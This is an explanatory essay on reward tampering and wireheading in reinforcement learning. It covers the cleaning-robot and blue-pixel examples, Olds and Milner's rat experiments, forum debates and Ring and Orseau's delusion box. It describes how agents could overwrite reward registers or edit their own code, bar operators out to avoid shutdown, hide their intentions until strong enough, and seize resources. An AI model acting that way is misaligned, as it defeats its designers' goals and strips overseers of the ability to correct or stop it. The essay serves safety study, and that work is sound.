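# Reward tampering: seizing a reward channel, rewriting one's own code, and which of them is wireheading

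## Reward, the channel that carries it, and where the agent ends

Reinforcement learning trains a machine, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, called the reward signal, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions followed by high numbers become more frequent. Designers choose the rule behind the number so that a high total corresponds to doing a task well, such as cleaning a floor or winning a game. Reward tampering happens when the agent changes the machinery that produces the number, in a way the designers did not intend, and so collects reward whether or not it does the task.

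An agent might tamper with its reward by holding a picture in front of a camera, editing a program on someone's computer, emotionally manipulating the person who gives the rewards, or rewriting its own code. Writers on AI safety call some of these methods "wireheading", but they disagree about which ones, and about whether the term requires an agent to alter itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) divides the designer's job into two parts: building an agent that is good at getting reward, and building a process that supplies it with suitable rewards. Problems arise when the agent can interfere with that process.

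### One step in a cleaning robot

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is in a room with twelve dirty patches of floor and a camera on the ceiling. The state of the room consists of the positions of the dirt, the furniture and the robot. The camera turns this state into an image, which goes to both the robot and the reward function. The robot uses the image to decide what to do. The reward function is a short program that compares each image with the previous one and gives a point for every dirty patch that has disappeared.

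The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes, usually by giving each available action a probability. Suppose that for this image the policy gives a probability of 40 per cent to vacuuming the patch underneath and 60 per cent to driving on, and that the robot happens to vacuum. The next image shows eleven dirty patches. The reward function subtracts eleven from twelve to get 1, and this number, the reward signal, travels by radio to a register in the robot's memory.

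Now the learning algorithm runs. Many such algorithms keep a value function, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. Say the estimate was 3.0 before the robot vacuumed and is 2.8 for the room as it now stands, and that reward one step away counts for 0.9 of reward now. The algorithm compares what happened with what it had estimated:

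δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 − 3.0 = 0.52

Here r is the reward signal, γ is the discount of 0.9, and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new situations. The result is positive, so vacuuming went better than expected. The algorithm raises V(s) slightly and updates the policy to make vacuuming a little more probable the next time a similar image comes in, perhaps 43 per cent instead of 40.

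That formula uses the reward only as a number, with no record of where it came from. If the robot had found a way to write 1,000 into the register, δ would have been 999.52, and the algorithm would have reinforced whatever the robot had just done.

Everything between the state of the room and the number in the register makes up the reward channel: the camera, the reward function, the radio link, the register itself. (Everitt and colleagues call it the reward process.) Where people rate the agent's work, the people belong to it too. The robot could interfere at any point, with different results:

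| Part | What the robot does | What follows | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of the room | Vacuums the floor | Dirt goes and points come | The intended task |
| State of the room | Tips out its dustbin and vacuums up the same dirt, over and over | Real dirt vanishes each time; the floor gets no cleaner | Reward gaming |
| Camera image | Waves a speckled card before the lens, then takes it away | The reward function counts the specks as dirt that has vanished | Input tampering |
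| Reward function | Edits the program to pay 1,000 points at every step | The image is true and the reward is not | Reward function tampering |
| Reward signal | Overwrites the register | The camera and program still work and no longer matter | Reward tampering; Everitt and colleagues group it with changes to the program |
| Learning update | Sets the size of the adjustments to zero | The policy stops changing; the reward signal is unaffected | Self-modification |
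| Policy | Writes itself new parameters | Behaviour changes; each behaviour earns what it earned before | Self-modification |

Self-modification is a change an agent makes to its own code, parameters or hardware. It can occur separately from tampering with the reward channel, as with the speckled card, where the agent tampers with the channel without modifying itself.

A utility function, which is easy to confuse with a reward function, assigns a number to each way the world might turn out. A utility maximiser ranks the outcomes it predicts by the utility function it holds when it chooses. If the robot's utility function counts clean patches of actual floor, it will rank the card trick low, because it predicts that the dirt will still be there afterwards. A reward maximiser chooses the actions it expects to produce the largest future reward signal, so it will rank the trick high if it predicts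 that the card will keep earning points. The robot described above need not be either kind of maximiser. Its policy may consist of habits that involve no prediction. It could still learn to tamper if it happened to pass the lens with something speckled on its back and its reward rose.

In reward gaming, an agent exploits a poorly chosen reward without tampering with it. The usual example is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which the aim is to finish the course but players score by hitting targets along the way. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles knocking them over, catching fire and ramming other boats. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei reported for OpenAI that it scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. The game counted every hit correctly, so the fault lay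 in using the score as the reward.

Some versions of *Super Mario* have a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code inside the game by making particular sequences of moves. Everitt and colleagues note that a capable agent could use it to maximise the score directly. Like the boat, the agent would only press buttons, but its button presses would rewrite the program that keeps the score. Rewarding the boat for finishing the course would have stopped it circling, but changing the score would not stop this agent, because it could overwrite any new score the designers chose.

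### Rats, electrodes and the origin of a word

The word "wireheading" goes back to an accident in a laboratory at McGill University. The National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *James Olds* (1999) describes how Olds was using a hand-held button to send brief electric shocks through an electrode in a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had last been shocked. The next step was to let the rat trigger the shocks itself.

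*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reports the experiment that followed. Each of fifteen rats had an electrode in one region of its brain and sat in a box with a large lever that sent current to the electrode when pressed. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a day's session had three hours with the current on and then thirty minutes with it off, and the experimenters scored the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. Four of the rats had the electrode in the septal area, a region in the middle of the brain. These four pressed the lever in 75 to 92 per cent of intervals with the current on and in 6 to 21 per cent with it off, according to the results table in SimpleStudy's revision notes, *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*.

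The effect depended heavily on where the electrode was placed. A rat with its electrode in the corpus callosum scored 6 per cent with current and 3 per cent without. Two rats with electrodes in the medial geniculate never pressed while the current was on but pressed in 21 to 31 per cent of intervals when it was off, which suggests that the shock there was unpleasant. Several sites were tested in only one animal, so the 1954 map of the brain is rough, but the gap for the septal rats is hard to dismiss.

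The more famous figures come from later experiments, reported in Olds (1958), *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*. Rats with electrodes in one part of the midbrain pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. Well-fed rats crossed an electrified grid to get the current, and bore more pain for it than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would bear for a meal. One animal pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again.

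The rats in the 1954 experiment ate normally outside the box, and the experimenters killed them to examine their brains. That experiment therefore cannot be the one described on AISafety.info, an introductory site, where some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst. The insatiable rats had electrodes in the hypothalamus, whereas rats stimulated in the septal area, the most prominent site in the 1954 study, did get enough. Olds describes one that pressed 1,000 times in an hour when it had one hour a day, and only 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had the whole day.

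Larry Niven's novella "Death by Ecstasy" (1969) opens with the discovery of a man who starved to death with a current running into the pleasure centre of his brain. Niven called people with this habit "wireheads", and AI researchers borrowed the word. AISafety.info applies "wireheading" to any case in which something stimulates an agent's reward mechanism directly while the agent's goals in the world go unmet.

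People have also been given control of electrodes in their own brains. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) recounts a 1963 study from Robert Heath's group at Tulane University, in which a man with electrodes in eight brain structures received a lever and a button to work them. The published account never mentions his consent. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a better documented case from ordinary medicine, in which doctors implanted an electrode in a 48-year-old woman's thalamus to treat chronic pain, and she found that it also produced erotic sensations. According to the passage quoted in Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008), she stimulated herself through the day, neglected her family, wore a sore into the finger that turned the dial, and "frequently tampered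 with the device" to get a stronger current. At times she begged for limits on her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

It is unclear whether the rat seized a channel outside itself or altered itself. The lever it pressed was an object in the box, but the circuit the lever closed ended inside the rat's skull. Surgeons had put the wire there, so the rat rewired nothing and only sent pulses down an existing path. Whether this counts as tampering also depends on whom one takes for the designer. To Olds and Milner, the lever was the task and the current was the reward, so a rat that pressed all afternoon was doing what they had built the box to measure. Compared with what the brain's reward circuits ordinarily respond to, such as food and sex, the current was a counterfeit reward that bypassed the senses. The woman with the pain implant comes closer to tampering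 in the everyday sense, because she interfered with the device as well as using it, though her device was also partly in her hand and partly in her head.

### Where the agent stops

Whether a robot's reward tampering counts as self-modification can depend on where an engineer installed a program. If a cleaning robot's reward function runs on the robot's own processor, beside the policy, then a robot that edits it is changing its own code, and most people would call that self-modification. If the same program runs on a computer in the next room, the same edit is an attack on outside equipment. If there is no program and the owner looks at the floor each evening and gives a mark, the robot has to work on a person, by pushing dirt where the owner never looks or by making itself so endearing that the marks drift upwards. (Something similar may already happen. Everitt and colleagues mention the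 hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotional states to generate more "likes", and count it as reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task was to serve useful content.) In all three cases, the robot raises its reward signal without cleaning the floor.

Experts place the line between agent and environment differently, sometimes within a single paper. Everitt and colleagues describe the typical reward function as a program "running on a nearby computer", but also remark that people often consider the reward process part of the agent. In their standard textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto adopt the convention that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. They always put the computation of reward there, even when it physically happens inside a robot, because it defines the robot's task. This convention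 works well for setting up a learning problem, but it rules out tampering by assumption, since an agent that could change the reward computation at will would violate it.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) trace such difficulties to an assumption in most theory that an agent is separate from its environment. Their example is Alexei, a video game player who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He never has to think about himself, because no part of him is in the game. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-seeking agent, is separate from its environment in the same way. It takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, averaged over every computable environment that fits its experience so far, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI itself is not computable,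 so none of the environments it considers can contain it.

Demski and Garrabrant's other character, Emmy, lives inside the world she acts on and is made of the same material. She is an embedded agent, so her actions can change her own parts. Unlike Alexei, she has no well-defined input and output channels. It is also unclear how much of the world counts as Emmy. They point out that if a second robot runs the same source code, she might think of herself as controlling one robot or both, depending on where she draws the boundary around herself.

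Every machine built so far is in Emmy's position. Its reward arrives through lenses, wires, memory chips and people, and its actions can affect some of these wherever we draw the agent's boundary. A definition based on self-modification may therefore only sort cases by where someone drew that boundary. But the boundary may matter, because an agent that can rewrite its own goals might behave differently from, or need different safeguards than, one that can only hang a picture in front of its camera. To decide, we have to ask in each case what the agent changed, what led it to do so, and what would have prevented the change.

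## The robot that wants blue pixels: a screen before the camera or a change to the code

A robot with a camera runs a short program, get_reward(), that counts the blue pixels in each image and returns the count as the robot's reward signal. The robot can raise this reward by looking for blue things, by hanging a blue screen in front of its lens, or by editing get_reward() to return an enormous number whatever the camera shows. In 2019, contributors to the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, used this example to work out whether the screen and the edited program are the same kind of failure.

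Their discussion began with a blog post from the AI laboratory DeepMind, *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*. A forum member wondered whether removing the incentive to tamper was wise, since an AI that can easily tamper with its reward might stop there and never do anything worse. A hackable reward would then work as a safeguard. Wei Dai replied that such an AI would have reason to defend its tampered reward against the people running it. After a few more exchanges, one commenter suspected that people were misunderstanding each other, because "wireheading" could mean either seizing a reward channel outside the agent or actual self-modification.

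### What is wrong with the screen

In the commenter's account, the robot uses its model of the world to predict that holding up a blue screen will bring a high reward. It holds up the screen, then tries to reduce the chance that anyone will take it away. Nothing inside the robot has changed, and it predicts and plans as well as before. The commenter concluded that this was not really wireheading, and that someone had simply programmed "a really dumb utility function". True wireheading, in the commenter's sense, would require the robot to change its own code or hardware, for example so that red counted as blue.

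This puts the screen in the same class as the CoastRunners boat, but a better-chosen reward would have fixed the boat's behavior. Suppose the blue robot's designers reward images of blue chairs instead of blue pixels. The robot can then play a film of blue chairs on its screen. The right film will satisfy any reward that depends only on images, so the screen is input tampering, like the vacuum cleaner's speckled card. To stop it, the designers have to keep the robot from covering its lens or give it an objective about the room itself. The commenter was right that the robot had not modified itself and that its objective was at fault, but rewarding a different kind of image would not have helped.

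### Reward and utility

Another participant could not see why a utility maximiser would ever change its utility function. The commenter answered that the confusion came from treating reward and utility as the same thing.

A utility maximiser scores every plan with its current utility function, including plans to replace that function. It usually gives such plans low scores, because a future self with other goals would neglect its present ones. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, the computer scientist Hibbard gives the same reason for not becoming a methamphetamine addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would change his motives until he no longer valued his health or his wife, and he values both now.

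A reward maximiser has no such function to consult. It receives numbers and has to learn which situations produce high ones. For this agent, the mechanism that turns the world into a number is another part of the world, and changing it is a good plan if that would produce higher numbers. Dewey had already drawn this contrast in *Learning What to Value* (2011), and expected a reward maximiser to predict and perhaps manipulate whoever gives the rewards.

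The commenter added that a utility maximiser built to value blue things has no reason to use a screen, unless it lacks object permanence and so forgets that the room is still there when it cannot see it. Designers could build one that does sit in front of a screen, but that would take more work, because they would have to give it a model of its own camera and a utility function over the pixels the camera detects.

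### Three plans and three objectives

Some invented figures make the difference easier to see. Suppose the robot has an hour to gather blue objects in a warehouse loading bay, and its camera takes images of one million pixels. The figures describe the situation at the end of the hour.

| Plan | Blue objects in the bay | Blue pixels, counted by today's get_reward() | Number that get_reward() returns |
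|---|---|---|---|
| Search the warehouse for blue things | 40 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Hold the blue screen before the camera | 1 (the screen) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Edit get_reward() to return a huge number | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000,000 |

A robot that values blue objects will search for them, since 40 is the best figure in its column. A robot that values blue pixels, as today's program counts them, will hold the screen up to the camera. It won't edit its code, because the camera would still show an empty bay, where today's program counts no blue pixels. A robot that maximises the number the program returns will edit the program.

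Call these robots the object counter, the pixel counter and the reward maximiser. Each looks for the plan π with the highest expected value, but of different quantities:

- object counter: E[N(x) | π]
- pixel counter: E[g₀(c(x)) | π]
- reward maximiser: E[gₓ(c(x)) | π]

Here x is the state of the world that the plan leads to, N(x) is the number of blue objects in the bay in that state, and c(x) is the image the camera would take. The function g₀ is get_reward() as it is written today, and gₓ is the version that would be running in state x. The object counter and the pixel counter are both utility maximisers, though the pixel counter has a poor utility function. The pixel counter and the reward maximiser differ only in the subscript on g. The pixel counter scores every plan with g₀, so a plan gains nothing by rewriting the program, whereas the reward maximiser scores a plan that rewrites the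 program with the rewritten version.

In an older forum discussion, a commenter objected that an agent with a complete view of its own code could compare many possible utility functions and install whichever gave the highest score. But an agent that does this must already be a reward maximiser, preferring high scores from whatever function is installed, and seeing the code only gives it the means. An object counter could make the same comparison and would find that none of the replacements puts more blue objects in the bay.

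The pixel counter and the reward maximiser assign the same values to searching and to holding up a screen. Someone who watches a robot hold up a screen therefore cannot tell whether it is a pixel counter, which will never touch its code, or a reward maximiser that has not yet found out how. If the warehouse had no screens and the robots could not reach their own code, all three would search.

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes a related problem for an idealised agent that learns its goal from what it observes. We send the agent a large reward when something in the world has pleased us, and it has to work out what that was. It may conclude that we were pleased by the sending of the reward itself. No observation can refute this, since every reward it has seen fits this explanation as well as the intended one. The agent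 therefore has reason to interfere with how its reward arrives. The object counter avoids this problem because its designers put the goal in directly, which assumes they could define a blue object in terms of the robot's own model of the world.

The reward maximiser's choice between the screen and the edit can also depend on the risk of a crash. If it thinks a botched edit would crash it and leave it with no reward, the edit's expected reward is a billion multiplied by the chance of success, while the screen offers a certain million. The robot therefore edits its code if it thinks the chance is better than one in a thousand, and otherwise holds up the screen. Its motive is the same either way. The commenter's distinction between a dumb objective and true wireheading classifies the two plans correctly, but a single robot can switch from one to the other because its estimate of the crash risk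 has changed. The object counter and the pixel counter would reject the edit even if it were certain to work.

### Changing a program without knowing whose it is

The commenter also described a robot that modifies itself by accident. Suppose the robot can read and write the memory of the computers around it, including the one it runs on. It notices that its reward is high whenever a certain number in one running program is high. It writes a huge number there, without knowing that the program is its own.

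The commenter gave two versions of this story, which involve different mistakes. In one, the number is the value that get_reward() returns. The robot is right that raising this number will raise its reward. It is wrong only about where the program is located, and the plan works.

In the other version, the number is the robot's estimate of how well things will turn out. High estimates tend to accompany high rewards if the robot forecasts well, but raising the estimate brings no reward, just as turning a barometer's needle to "fair" does not stop the rain. If the program then returned the same huge estimate for every plan, the robot could not choose between them. According to the commenter, a utility maximiser with a decent model of the world would avoid this because it would recognise that the number and the outcome were only correlated.

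Both accidents can happen because the robot does not think of itself as an object in the world. AIXI is the extreme case, since it appears in none of the environments it considers. *The Problem with AIXI*, an essay in dialogue form, points out that even a camera pointed at AIXI's own memory cells would not fix this. AIXI would learn to predict what the camera shows but would remain sure that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. One speaker suggests using rewards to teach it caution, and another replies that punishment would come too late once AIXI had smashed itself with an anvil.

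*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) uses "accidentally" for a different situation, in which an agent corrupts its reward function as a side effect of trying to improve itself. That agent knows it is editing its own code but does not foresee what the edit will do.

At the end of the exchange, a participant was still curious whether a robot would ever modify itself on purpose. The reward maximiser in the table would. It will edit get_reward() even if it knows the program is part of its own code, because the edit will make the returned number higher. Knowing the code is its own might make it more careful about crashing, but gives it no other reason to hold back. It would make the same edit for the same reason if the program ran on a computer across the room. So if we know that a reward maximiser's tampering was self-modification, we know where the program was, but very little about why the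 robot changed it.

### The safety valve

In April 2018 the cognitive scientist Joscha Bach tweeted what he called the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of *The Big Lebowski*. It holds that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, a post on kottke.org, calls the tweet tongue-in-cheek and presents it as an answer to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had imagined an AI that makes paperclips at humanity's expense.

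A later forum post, *The Lebowski Theorem*, tries to state the idea charitably. On this view, an AI clever enough to kill everyone to make more paperclips would have easier options. It could bribe a person to edit its program, build a second version of itself whose rewards are easier to earn, or aim gamma rays at its own memory until its counter reads the maximum. When advanced AI goes wrong, the most likely result would therefore be a machine that has rewarded itself and done no great harm.

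This answers Bostrom only if the paperclip maker is a reward maximiser. If it is a utility maximiser that values paperclips, bribery and gamma rays are bad plans because neither produces paperclips. Bach's theorem doesn't apply to an AI like that, however intelligent it is.

The 2019 post took the theorem further and stated how confident its author was in each step. The author was fairly confident that tampering would attract an unsafe AI much more often than any roundabout scheme for changing the world to suit its objective. An AI smart enough to spend its time tampering would not need to become any smarter, so easy tampering would keep dangerous systems from developing. Research that makes AI uninterested in tampering might remove this protection before anything better was available. Most speculatively, the author suggested that moderate progress in AI safety could be far more dangerous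 than very little.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* had made a similar suggestion in a footnote, for another reason. It said that an agent that only maximises expected reward might never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. This reasoning applies to AIXI and the robot that edits itself by accident, but not to a reward maximiser that knows which computer it runs on.

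### Guarding a tampered reward

Wei Dai objected that hackable rewards do not make much of a safety valve. Once the tampering has worked, the robot's reward is as high as it can go, and the only thing left to improve is how long that reward lasts. The operators can still switch the robot off or restore the old program. To be safe from that, Dai argued, the robot would have to take control of everything around it and leave no other agents in the universe, except any that shared its aims. If for some reason it did not try to protect itself, its builder would probably shut it down and try a different design, which would probably still be unsafe.

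The strength of this motive depends on how far ahead the robot looks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the robot cares about every future day equally, that the edited program gives it one unit of reward a day, and that each day there is a 1 per cent chance that someone switches it off for good. Counting the first day, it can expect 1/0.01 = 100 units in all. If it bars the warehouse door to keep people out and cuts the daily risk to 0.1 per cent, it can expect 1,000.

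If each day counts for only half as much as the day before, the expected total is 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.99), or about 1.98, without the barricade and 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.999), or about 2.00, with it. The gain is less than 1 per cent, and a small loss or risk from building the barricade would outweigh it. Another commenter made the same point about an AI that wants as much current as possible to flow through a certain wire. An AI that plans for the long term takes over the universe and stores the energy so that it can gradually turn it into electricity, but a short-sighted enough one might run a high voltage through itself at once and burn out. Cohen and colleagues include short-sightedness, which they call myopia, among the approaches to avoiding the problem, though they have concerns about every approach they discuss.

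Others have reached Dai's conclusion. *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a paper on getting AI systems to accept correction, warns that an agent might find an unexpected way to take the reward channel from its operators, and would then give itself maximum reward and defend the channel from interference. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the argument further, comparing the AI to a bear cub that does tricks for fish until it is fully grown and realises it can take the fish from the trainer's hands. An AI that understands how it was trained may see that every past success ended with a high value in some memory location, and conclude that it could write the value there itself. Its operators might notice and object, so the best plan also includes securing electricity and spare parts for the computer and preventing the operators from shutting it down. That could mean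 controlling much of the economy. Until it was strong enough to do all this, the AI would behave well and hide its intentions.

The agent could also compete with people for energy. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports that Cohen and his co-authors expect a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind to win that competition and leave no energy for growing food. This conclusion rests on two assumptions, and Cohen asks whether researchers can design advanced agents for which they don't hold.

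All of these arguments assume that the agent tries to maximise reward and can carry out long plans. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls tampering the uniquely rational course for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously, but an agent trained with rewards need not try to maximise them. Some researchers on the forum argue that if an agent comes to value making diamonds before it knows anything about its own training, it may still value that after it finds out. The 2025 paper also grants that the AI would presumably have no chance to tamper during training, so it would have to infer from general knowledge that tampering, which it had never tried, would bring more reward than anything it had.

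### Rewriting expectations instead

A commenter suggested that a robot able to rewrite its own code would have a much easier option than taking over the universe. It could change the part that makes predictions so that it always predicts a 100 per cent chance of survival, and it would feel just as secure. The commenter asked why a robot that was going to wirehead would stop short of this.

The reply was that a robot can use its current expectations to judge a change to those expectations, and that such a robot would be very easy to build. Suppose the robot believes it has a 90 per cent chance of still running in a year if it bars the door, and a 40 per cent chance if it does nothing. If it only rewrites its predictor, it will then believe the chance is 100 per cent. But its current predictor still puts the chance under that plan at 40 per cent, because rewriting the predictor doesn't make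 the robot any harder to unplug, so the robot bars the door.

The commenter asked why the robot would then be willing to change its reward function, since the reward function and the predictor are both code. The robot looks for the plan with the highest expected reward, according to its present predictor. That predictor correctly forecasts that editing get_reward() will change the reward that actually arrives, whereas editing the predictor would change only what the robot believes later. The pixel counter refuses to rewrite get_reward() for a similar reason, because it scores plans with the version it has now.

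The commenter also argued that once the edited get_reward() returns the same large number in every situation, nothing that happens outside should matter to the robot any more. Whether this follows depends on how the robot uses get_reward() when it plans.

The reward maximiser predicts the numbers it will receive on each future day and adds them up. If someone switches it off, it receives no more numbers, so it still prefers the futures in which it keeps running, and Dai's argument applies to it in full. The pixel counter imagines a future and scores it by running get_reward() on the imagined picture. After the edit, every future gets the same score, including the ones where the robot has been scrapped, so it has no preference between them. But the pixel counter would never have chosen to make the edit, because it would have been choosing with the old program. It could get into this state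 only by accident, or because someone else made the change.

So the indifferent robot in the safety-valve argument is possible, but a robot that plans its tampering will usually not become indifferent. It will still plan the way it did before, so it will have a reason to protect its new reward. The harmless outcomes come mostly from robots that tamper clumsily or barely look ahead.

The commenter who imagined the current in the wire thought that an AI might well destroy itself this way if it got access to its own internals before it understood what it was. But it might first write a second program, on another computer, to keep the current in the original wire as high as possible. If the AI then burned itself out, the second program would pull the fried circuit boards out of the rubbish and use whatever resources it could get to power and protect them. The commenter compared counting on such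 failures for safety to aiming a rocket at Mars and accidentally hitting the Moon.

### What the builders do next

When Dai challenged the claim, the 2019 post's author restated it as one about training. To become superintelligent, a system has to get through a long process without being sidetracked by some easy way to raise its reward. The author was unsure whether any system built without attention to safety could do so. Dai thought this more sensible than Bach's version, but pointed out that developers want AI that does useful work, so they will secure whichever channels their systems start tampering with, whether or not safety researchers help them.

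Later experience favours Dai. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the exploitation of flawed rewards as commonplace by 2025 and reports little sign that AI progress was slowing that year. Most of those cases are reward gaming, so they do not directly test the claim about tampering, but they show that developers can keep making systems more capable while those systems continue to exploit flawed rewards.

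Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* suggests that developers choose in advance which motive an AI is likely to have if it learns to exploit its rewards. The hope is that the AI will then do so from a harmless motive, and that the habit won't develop into something dangerous.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* bears more directly on the robot behind its barricade. It argues that AI systems may well end up with unintended wants that take little to satisfy, and names some forms of reward-seeking as the most notable candidate. Refusing to satisfy such wants needlessly turns the AI into an adversary. The paper therefore proposes that developers consider giving the AI what it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, provided that this doesn't make it less useful or risk giving it larger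 ambitions. If the blue robot's owners gave it the maximum reward every day, it would have much less to gain by barring the door, though only while it expected them to continue.

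## The delusion box: an agent that controls its inputs but cannot change itself

The blue robot could reach both its lens and its code, so its story does not show what would happen if it could reach only the lens. Ring and Orseau model this case mathematically in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). In the first half of the paper, an agent can rewrite everything it perceives but cannot change its own program. In the second half, the program is part of the world, and both the agent and its surroundings can alter it.

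### A box between the agent and the world

Ring and Orseau base their agents on AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker that stands outside its environment. AIXI treats each possible environment as a computer program and gives a program of n bits a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so one that is ten bits shorter than another counts about a thousand times as much. To value an action, it works out what it would probably observe, what it would do next, what it would observe after that, and so on up to a horizon. Two equations describe this:

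v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, a is an action, o is an observation, and ρ(o | ha) is the probability the agent assigns to observing o after history h and action a. The utility of history h is u(h), and w is the weight the agent gives a future moment, depending on how far ahead it is. For AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward. Ring and Orseau change only u and w to get agents with other aims.

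A "delusion box" sits between the agent and the world. The box applies a function d to each observation from the world, and the agent receives the result. The agent writes d itself, because each of its actions includes both an instruction to the world and a program for the box. At first the box passes everything through unchanged, and the agent has to discover by exploring that its actions also program the box.

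The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of each observation, so it can have the box replace the reward and leave the rest of the observation intact. This is more like overwriting the vacuum cleaner's register than like waving a speckled card. For an agent that judges its success by what it observes, using the box is input tampering. Hibbard considers the box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's experiment, because the rat also raised its own reward by acting.

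### How sure the agent has to be

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the agent expects an average reward of r if it leaves the box alone, and that it gives probability P to there being a box at all. If it tries to set the box to report 1 for ever, it gets 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it doesn't, so the attempt is worth at least P. If it doesn't try, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, which comes to at most Pr + (1 − P). The attempt is certainly the better choice when

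P > Pr + 1 − P, which rearranges to P > 1/(2 − r).

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work will use the box by the time it is about 67 per cent sure the box exists (1/1.5), while one that expects 0.9 will wait until it is about 91 per cent sure (1/1.1).

The agent may well switch earlier, because this calculation uses the assumptions most favourable to honest work, including that an honest agent would earn the full reward of 1 in a world without a box. If honest work earns r in both kinds of world and a failed attempt earns nothing, the agent switches as soon as P exceeds r, at 50 and 90 per cent in the two examples. Raising the reward for honest work makes the agent wait for stronger evidence, but it will still use the box once it is sure enough, unless honest work already earns the maximum.

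Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to make P as high as the argument needs. An agent that is already doing well might not explore, and then it would never find the box. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) also remarks that their arguments are written formally but are not complete proofs. Their main conclusion is still hard to dispute for an agent that maximises the number it receives and knows it can set that number.

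### Agents that want something other than reward

One might blame the reward signal for this and give the agent some other aim. Ring and Orseau try three.

Their goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 for reaching a goal, which it can do only once, and each step of delay halves that value. It judges success from its observations alone, so it can use the box to show itself a short sequence that looks like success. If the shortest convincing sequence takes k steps and real success takes l steps, the agent will use the box if P, the probability that the box exists, exceeds 2^(k−l). For a three-step sequence and a ten-step task, the threshold is 1/128, or less than 1 per cent, because the box saves seven steps that would each halve the utility.

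The prediction-seeking agent scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. To predict a complicated world well, it must first learn that world in detail, and it will make many mistakes while learning. It will make far fewer if it learns only that the world contains a delusion box. Once the agent thinks that such a box more likely than not exists, it can program the box to show something perfectly predictable, such as an endless row of zeros, and make no more mistakes.

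Both of these agents blind themselves to the world because they have to replace their observations of it. The reward-seeking agent falsifies only its reward. Ring and Orseau compare it to a human drug user, but point out that it can still reason and receive information about the world.

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. Its utility is −ρ(h), so it prefers histories it would have considered improbable beforehand. The box is of little use to it, because the agent wrote the box's program and so can be surprised only by the world outside, not by the box's output. Ring and Orseau argue that the optimal version of this agent, which plans with full knowledge of the true environment, will not use the box consistently. They expect much the same behavior from a version that has to learn about its environment. The agent could still try the box occasionally.

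They conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. Hibbard objects that its aim is very specialised. For example, a robot that seeks only surprising observations has no particular reason to clean a floor. Hibbard also argues that designers need a remedy that works for many kinds of agent.

### When the world can rewrite the agent

So far the agents have risked nothing by using the box. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau store the agent's code inside the environment, but an infinitely fast computer outside the environment runs it. Each action now has a third part, a proposal for the agent's code at the next step. The environment returns the code that will actually run, which may differ from the proposal. An agent can therefore lose its program, and Ring and Orseau call such agents mortal.

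For comparison, the paper defines a survival agent, which gets 1 at every step on which its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Such an agent can become timid. Suppose that whenever it takes a certain action, the environment deletes its program for one step and then restores it. After enough experience of this, the agent will never take that action again, so it will never find out if the punishment later stops.

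Ring and Orseau then show that a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box can behave exactly like the survival agent. They prove this for a special case in which only two programs can ever run, the original agent or a "simpleton" that always does the same thing and sets the box to report a reward of 0. The original agent also still receives true information about the world alongside its false reward. An optimal agent keeps the box set to 1 while the original program runs, so the reward is 1 exactly when the original code is in place. This is the survival agent's utility function. Both agents look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices.

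Wei Dai reached a similar conclusion about the tampering robot, whose only remaining concern was how long its reward would last. But the reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the survival agent only when the simpleton is the only alternative. If a third program acted differently in the world but also kept the box set to 1, the survival agent would resist being replaced by it. The reward-seeking agent would lose nothing, because it only needs some program to keep the box set to 1, not necessarily its own. Ring and Orseau still claim more generally that such agents can behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances", and they expect an agent that has to learn about its environment to end up behaving in the same way.

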